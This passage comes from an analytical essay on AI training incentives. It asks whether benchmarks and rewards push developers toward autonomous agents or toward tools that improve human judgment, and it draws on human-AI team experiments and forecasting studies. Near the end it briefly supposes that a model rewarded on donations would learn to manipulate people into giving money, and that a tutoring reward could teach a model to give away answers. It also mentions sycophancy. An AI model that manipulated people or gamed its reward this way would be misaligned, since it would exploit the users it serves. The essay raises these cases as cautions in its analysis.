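Announcements show what a company thinks will impress buyers, which may differ from what it trains its models to do. Figures for spending on training environments by type of task would be better evidence, but AI companies keep most of these figures private.

The work that follows a new measure is better evidence of whether measurement directs effort. Several groups used HealthBench to train or test models with rubric rewards, and Anthropic reduced sycophancy in relationship guidance once it had a classifier to measure the problem. In both cases, people worked on advice after they could measure it, and they improved the part that was measured, which was the content or tone of a reply.

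### Customers, research and measurement

Branwen's point that customers want finished work is a rival explanation for the concentration on agents. Yi and colleagues offer a simple way to calculate when a customer should pay for a person's help as well. If a method succeeds with probability *s* and costs *c*, a job of value *V* brings an expected *sV* − *c*. Adding the person is worthwhile when the job is worth more than

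*V\** = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁),

where 1 stands for the AI alone and 2 for the AI with a person. Suppose that feedback adds $12 to the cost of a job. With Claude Sonnet 4's success rates, *V\** is 12 / (0.512 − 0.398), or about $105. If a later agent succeeds 80% of the time alone and 85% with feedback, *V\** rises to $240. Customers will then leave the person out of more jobs, and developers will have less reason to improve the collaboration.

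This reasoning applies to jobs that customers are happy to hand over, but much of the demand is for help with work that people still do themselves. Kulveit and colleagues note that Anthropic's index of Claude use automatically classified 52% of tasks as augmentation, up from 47% in 2025. An American Medical Association survey cited by The Decoder found that 72% of US doctors used AI in clinical practice in 2026, up from 48% a year earlier. A lack of customers therefore can't fully explain the lack of good benchmarks for advice.

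AI companies' wish to automate their own research is another possible cause. But it would also give them a reason to work on judgment, since poor judgment caused the failure of the two research papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write. If companies now invest heavily in research judgment without a good score for it, that would be evidence against premise 4.

Developers' concentration on coding could be explained by how easily it is measured, by customer demand, or by the wish to automate AI research. Health advice is a better case for telling these explanations apart, because it does little to automate AI research and a doctor who consults a chatbot isn't buying finished work. OpenAI built benchmarks for it anyway, and released the second one together with a product for doctors. That suggests demand came first and the benchmark followed, so benchmarks may be as much a result of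 developers' priorities as a cause.

Premise 4, unlike demand, still explains why OpenAI built a benchmark that grades replies rather than decisions. Doctors and patients want better decisions, but an AI judge can grade a reply in seconds, while measuring decisions takes a trial with thousands of people. The Oxford trial has now shown companies a practical way to do this. Comparing two models costs around £13,000, so a company that continues to test only replies will have some reason other than cost.

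## Whether better judgment in AI helps people or agents

Suppose developers solved the problem in premise 3, the lack of a good reward for judgment support, and trained models to plan, weigh evidence and forecast as well as they now write code. These models would give people better advice, but they could also run agents, and an agent with good judgment needs less help from people. Agents could therefore remain as far ahead of judgment-support tools as before.

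### Why agents might gain more

Poor judgment is the current limit on long unsupervised work by AI agents. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues observed did all the engineering but abandoned their hypotheses after weak tests. A model that could forecast how much a small test would reveal might have avoided that mistake.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how better judgment can replace supervision. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions, any of which can ruin it, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. Working alone, it will complete 36% of projects (0.95²⁰). If a person checks the work after every five decisions, the model has a 77% chance of reaching each check without a mistake. If better training raises its accuracy to 99%, it will complete 82% of projects alone, and it can make 25 decisions in a row with about the same risk of a mistake as it previously had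 over five. Since that is more decisions than the whole project requires, an employer who used to pay for four checks per project may decide to pay for none.

A person who makes the same 20 decisions with the model's advice also benefits, but less. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on her own and ignores a quarter of the advice at random. Switching to the better model raises her chance of completing the project from 28% to 52%, about half the agent's gain. She would do much better if she could tell when the advice was wrong and ignored it mainly then.

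*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes using AI to improve political leaders' decisions, but calls this research area tentative. The paper warns that the research would be less useful for safety if it had hard-to-avoid "capabilities externalities", meaning that it also made AI more capable in general. A reward for good judgment would probably have this side effect, because planning and forecasting are useful for almost any goal.

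Forecasting companies already sell to both kinds of user. Hedge funds buy forecasts to make money, and customers of Mantic use its forecasts when they trade, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Theo Summer, a co-founder of another start-up, Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that an AI system can bet on hundreds of markets every week, and reports FutureSearch's claim that it is beating the stock market by 25%. Such figures come from founders, and those whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

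Trading is unusually easy to delegate because the goal is simple and a trader can keep each bet small. For example, a contract might cost 50 cents and pay $1 if an event happens. If a model gives the event a 60% chance, a program can buy the contract and expect to make 10 cents, without anybody reading the forecast. Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it gives a large American company scenarios for how regulation of its industry may develop. These customers can't turn a probability directly into an action, so people presumably still decide what to do.

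### Helping a person and beating the AI

Whether a person "gains" from working with AI depends on the comparison. Let *Q* be the quality of the decisions, such as the percentage that are correct. Then

augmentation gain = *Q*(together) − *Q*(person alone),

synergy = *Q*(together) − max[*Q*(person alone), *Q*(AI alone)].

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026), a review of chess research, warns that better human performance with AI doesn't establish synergy. For example, a chess player who copies a strong engine's moves has a large augmentation gain but no synergy, because the engine would have played just as well without them.

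An experiment by Cabrera and others shows the difference. People identified fake hotel reviews and classified pictures of birds, with and without suggestions from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation gain | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

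On the hotel reviews, the AI scored 18 points higher than people working alone, and using it raised people's scores by 14 points. If a better AI scored 91%, its lead would double to 36 points, and people who gained the same share of that lead would score 83% with its help. The augmentation gain would double to 28 points, but synergy, the combined score minus the AI's score alone, would fall from −4 to −8. Better judgment in AI can therefore help people more while also giving an employer more reason to leave them out.

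### What experiments on human–AI teams have found

The figures above come from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation of the scores to make different tasks comparable. The average augmentation gain was 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But average synergy was −0.23, so on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

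The average combines cases where people were better than the AI, with synergy of +0.46, and cases where the AI was better, with synergy of −0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a new reward that raised AI's judgment above people's on more tasks would also increase the number of tasks on which leaving the final decision to a person makes the result worse.

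Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found an augmentation gain of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35, or −0.20 with outliers excluded. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments showed the same pattern.

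The comparison is somewhat unfair to teams, because researchers learn which partner was better only after the experiment, while someone with a real decision may have to guess. Chance also inflates the higher-scoring partner's result. If a person and an AI are equally accurate, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will exceed their true accuracy by about 1.1 points on average. This is too small to explain the loss on hotel reviews, but it could change the result of a close comparison.

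People may also have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included experiments in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session and never found out how they had done.

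| Experiments | Average synergy with feedback | Average synergy without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Those in which the AI explained its advice | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 estimate is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between them may explain the contrast. But it makes sense that an explanation mainly helps people who can find out whether it was any good, and otherwise makes bad advice more convincing.

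Advice lacks this kind of quick feedback. The woman with the job offer won't learn within 30 seconds whether the AI was right, and she won't get 29 more offers to practice on. The delay that makes it hard to train an adviser also makes it hard for her to learn when to trust one. A developer who found something to measure in place of the delayed outcome could train the model on it and also use it to show her how often the model had been right on similar questions.

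How people use AI seems to matter as well. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found more synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this result was exploratory. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment with teams of three, 14 of which used one of four language models. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess, and others went back and forth with it. The participants' own abilities predicted success better than the model's benchmark scores did, but with only three or four teams per model, the experiment could hardly have detected differences between models.

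### A forecast that people made worse

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper led from the University of Michigan, reports the most direct test on a question of business judgment. The researchers had GPT-5 write anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long, of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models predicted which project in every possible pair would raise more, and 346 managers each did the same for three pairs. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without AI or the internet. The researchers registered the predictions before anyone knew the results.

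They scored each ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor, combined | 0.67 |

Adding the best human forecaster to the best model made the forecast worse, which Csaszar and colleagues call an "augmentation trap". Csaszar said in Michigan Ross' *Study Finds AI Outperformed Humans in a Strategic Foresight Tournament*, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

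That goes further than the experiment does. Nobody worked with the AI. The researchers combined finished rankings afterward, giving the investor and the model equal weight, and equal weight is a bad choice when one forecaster is much better. Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and a person's by 20, and their errors are unrelated. A simple average misses by

√(10² + 20²) / 2 ≈ 11.2 points,

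which is worse than the AI alone. But giving the AI a weight of 80% and the person 20% reduces the error to

√(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²) ≈ 8.9 points.

Although the person is the weaker forecaster, they still improve the combined forecast as long as their errors differ enough from the AI's. If the correlation between the two sets of errors were 0.5, the best weight for the person's forecast would be zero. Xu and colleagues make the same point about groups of models, where a weak forecaster with independent errors can add more than a strong one that repeats the others' information.

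The experiment also compared the combination with the best single model, which the researchers could identify only after the projects had closed. Someone choosing a model in advance might have chosen a worse one. On a second set of 26 projects, one version of GPT-5 scored 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63. In the set of 30 projects, the difference between 0.74 and 0.67 is small enough that it could easily be chance.

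People did better on another measure, which tested whether they could find the few projects that would raise a lot of money. This is what an investor mainly needs to do. Although the managers as a group ranked the whole list poorly, their combined top five raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about the same as the leading models' choices. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much as the actual top five.

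The result is still a good reason not to assume that a human check always improves a forecast. It applies best when everyone has the same short written summary, the goal is clear and the AI is much better at the task. Interactive help can produce a different result. In *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six forecasting questions and could consult a language model. Those with either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that gave no numerical predictions. This is an augmentation gain rather than synergy, but it shows that people can use a model's forecasting skill to improve their own forecasts.

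### What people still bring

The Kickstarter experiment removed most of the advantages a person might have, because the investors couldn't meet the founders and the researchers had already chosen the question. Csaszar and colleagues expect that when good forecasts become common, companies will compete on private data, asking better questions and acting quickly.

Private information can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a model gives the woman's new employer a 70% chance of surviving for three years, but she learned at her interview that its largest customer had left. If 40% of companies that fail lose their largest customer beforehand, compared with 10% of those that survive, the chance of survival drops to 37%. But she can give this information to the model, which will probably do the calculation better than she would, and an agent with access to her email might already have it. Her private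 information therefore gives her a role in the forecast only until the model has it too.

Her goals are harder to hand over. No forecast of rents or layoffs determines how much she should value living near her parents, and she may work that out only while thinking about the choice. In 1960, the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider proposed a similar division of labor, in which people would set the goals and criteria while computers did the routine work that prepares a decision (recounted in Tong, 2026, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*). Forecasting is no longer routine work, but his view that people should set the goals still applies.

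People also have authority that they can't or won't delegate. A city council has to vote on free buses even if a model would choose better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation gain is a suitable measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Keeping a person involved can also make sense if they lower average accuracy but prevent rare disasters. Suppose an AI alone makes €100 mistakes in 5% of cases and €100,000 mistakes in 0.1%. Its mistakes cost an average of €105 per case. If a person's involvement raises the rate of €100 mistakes to 8% but cuts the rate of €100,000 mistakes to 0.02%, the average falls to €28.

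Better advice could therefore be very valuable to institutions that will never delegate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of leaders having to decide quickly under great pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI advice could radically improve on unaided human judgment, even on political and ethical questions, and that systems could earn trust through a record of accurate forecasts. FutureSearch's system gave Astral Codex Ten a researched forecast in five minutes for $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

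Cheap, accurate advice doesn't help people who ignore it, though. Astral Codex Ten points out that governments already adopt policies that no honest expert supports, and doubts that one more expert will change this. The blogger asked two AI systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a goal of the blogger's own movement. They answered 1% and 2.2%. The blogger kept hoping, reasoning that such an unusual question was probably outside what the systems are good at. That may be right, but officials can always give the same reason for dismissing a forecast they dislike.

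In his newsletter, Telling the Future (2026), Robert de Neufville argues that people who make decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. A trading program needs only the probability, so rewarding AI for accurate probabilities may give the program everything it needs but give people only part of what they need.

### A test for any proposed reward

The choice of reward can influence who benefits. A reward can score either the AI's answer or what a person does or knows after receiving it. If a program could calculate the reward without that person, the reward scores the answer, and training will improve the answer whether or not it helps anybody.

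| Reward | What it scores | Could a program calculate it without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast score | The AI's probability | Yes |
| Rubric | The AI's text | Yes, with an AI judge |
| Tutoring outcome | What a student can later do alone | No |
| Debate judge's accuracy | What the judge believes after the debate | Not if the judge is a person |

Scoring a model's forecasts helps both agents and people, but it doesn't train the model to make those forecasts useful to a reader. Developers can train for this by scoring a person's forecast before and after a conversation with the model, as in the earlier example of the anonymous company accounts.

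A rubric has the same limitation even when it includes a criterion such as "explains the risks clearly". An AI judge can give full marks to an explanation that the woman misunderstands. If she instead wrote down the main risks in her own words and the judge marked her list, the reward would depend on her understanding.

For tutoring, it matters when students are tested. Suppose they solve 60% of problems before using an AI tutor, 90% while using it, and 58% a week later without it. A reward based on their work with the tutor would be +30 points and would teach the model to give away answers, while one based on the later test would be −2 points. Most studies of human–AI teams can't detect this difference because they measure performance only while people have the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't cover learning or whether people retain skills.

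A reward can depend on what a person does without being good for that person. For example, a model rewarded for how much someone donates after talking with it would learn to extract money. The reward also has to measure something the person would want to improve, such as the accuracy of their beliefs or their skill at a task.

The accuracy of a debate's judge meets that condition, since the judge wants to reach the right answer. But people still might not be the main beneficiaries. If debates reliably lead human judges to the truth, a company can use debates to check agents' work on tasks that no program can score, and then train the agents on the verdicts. The company might also replace the judges with a model that predicts their decisions, because people are slow and expensive. The reward would then no longer depend on any person's understanding.
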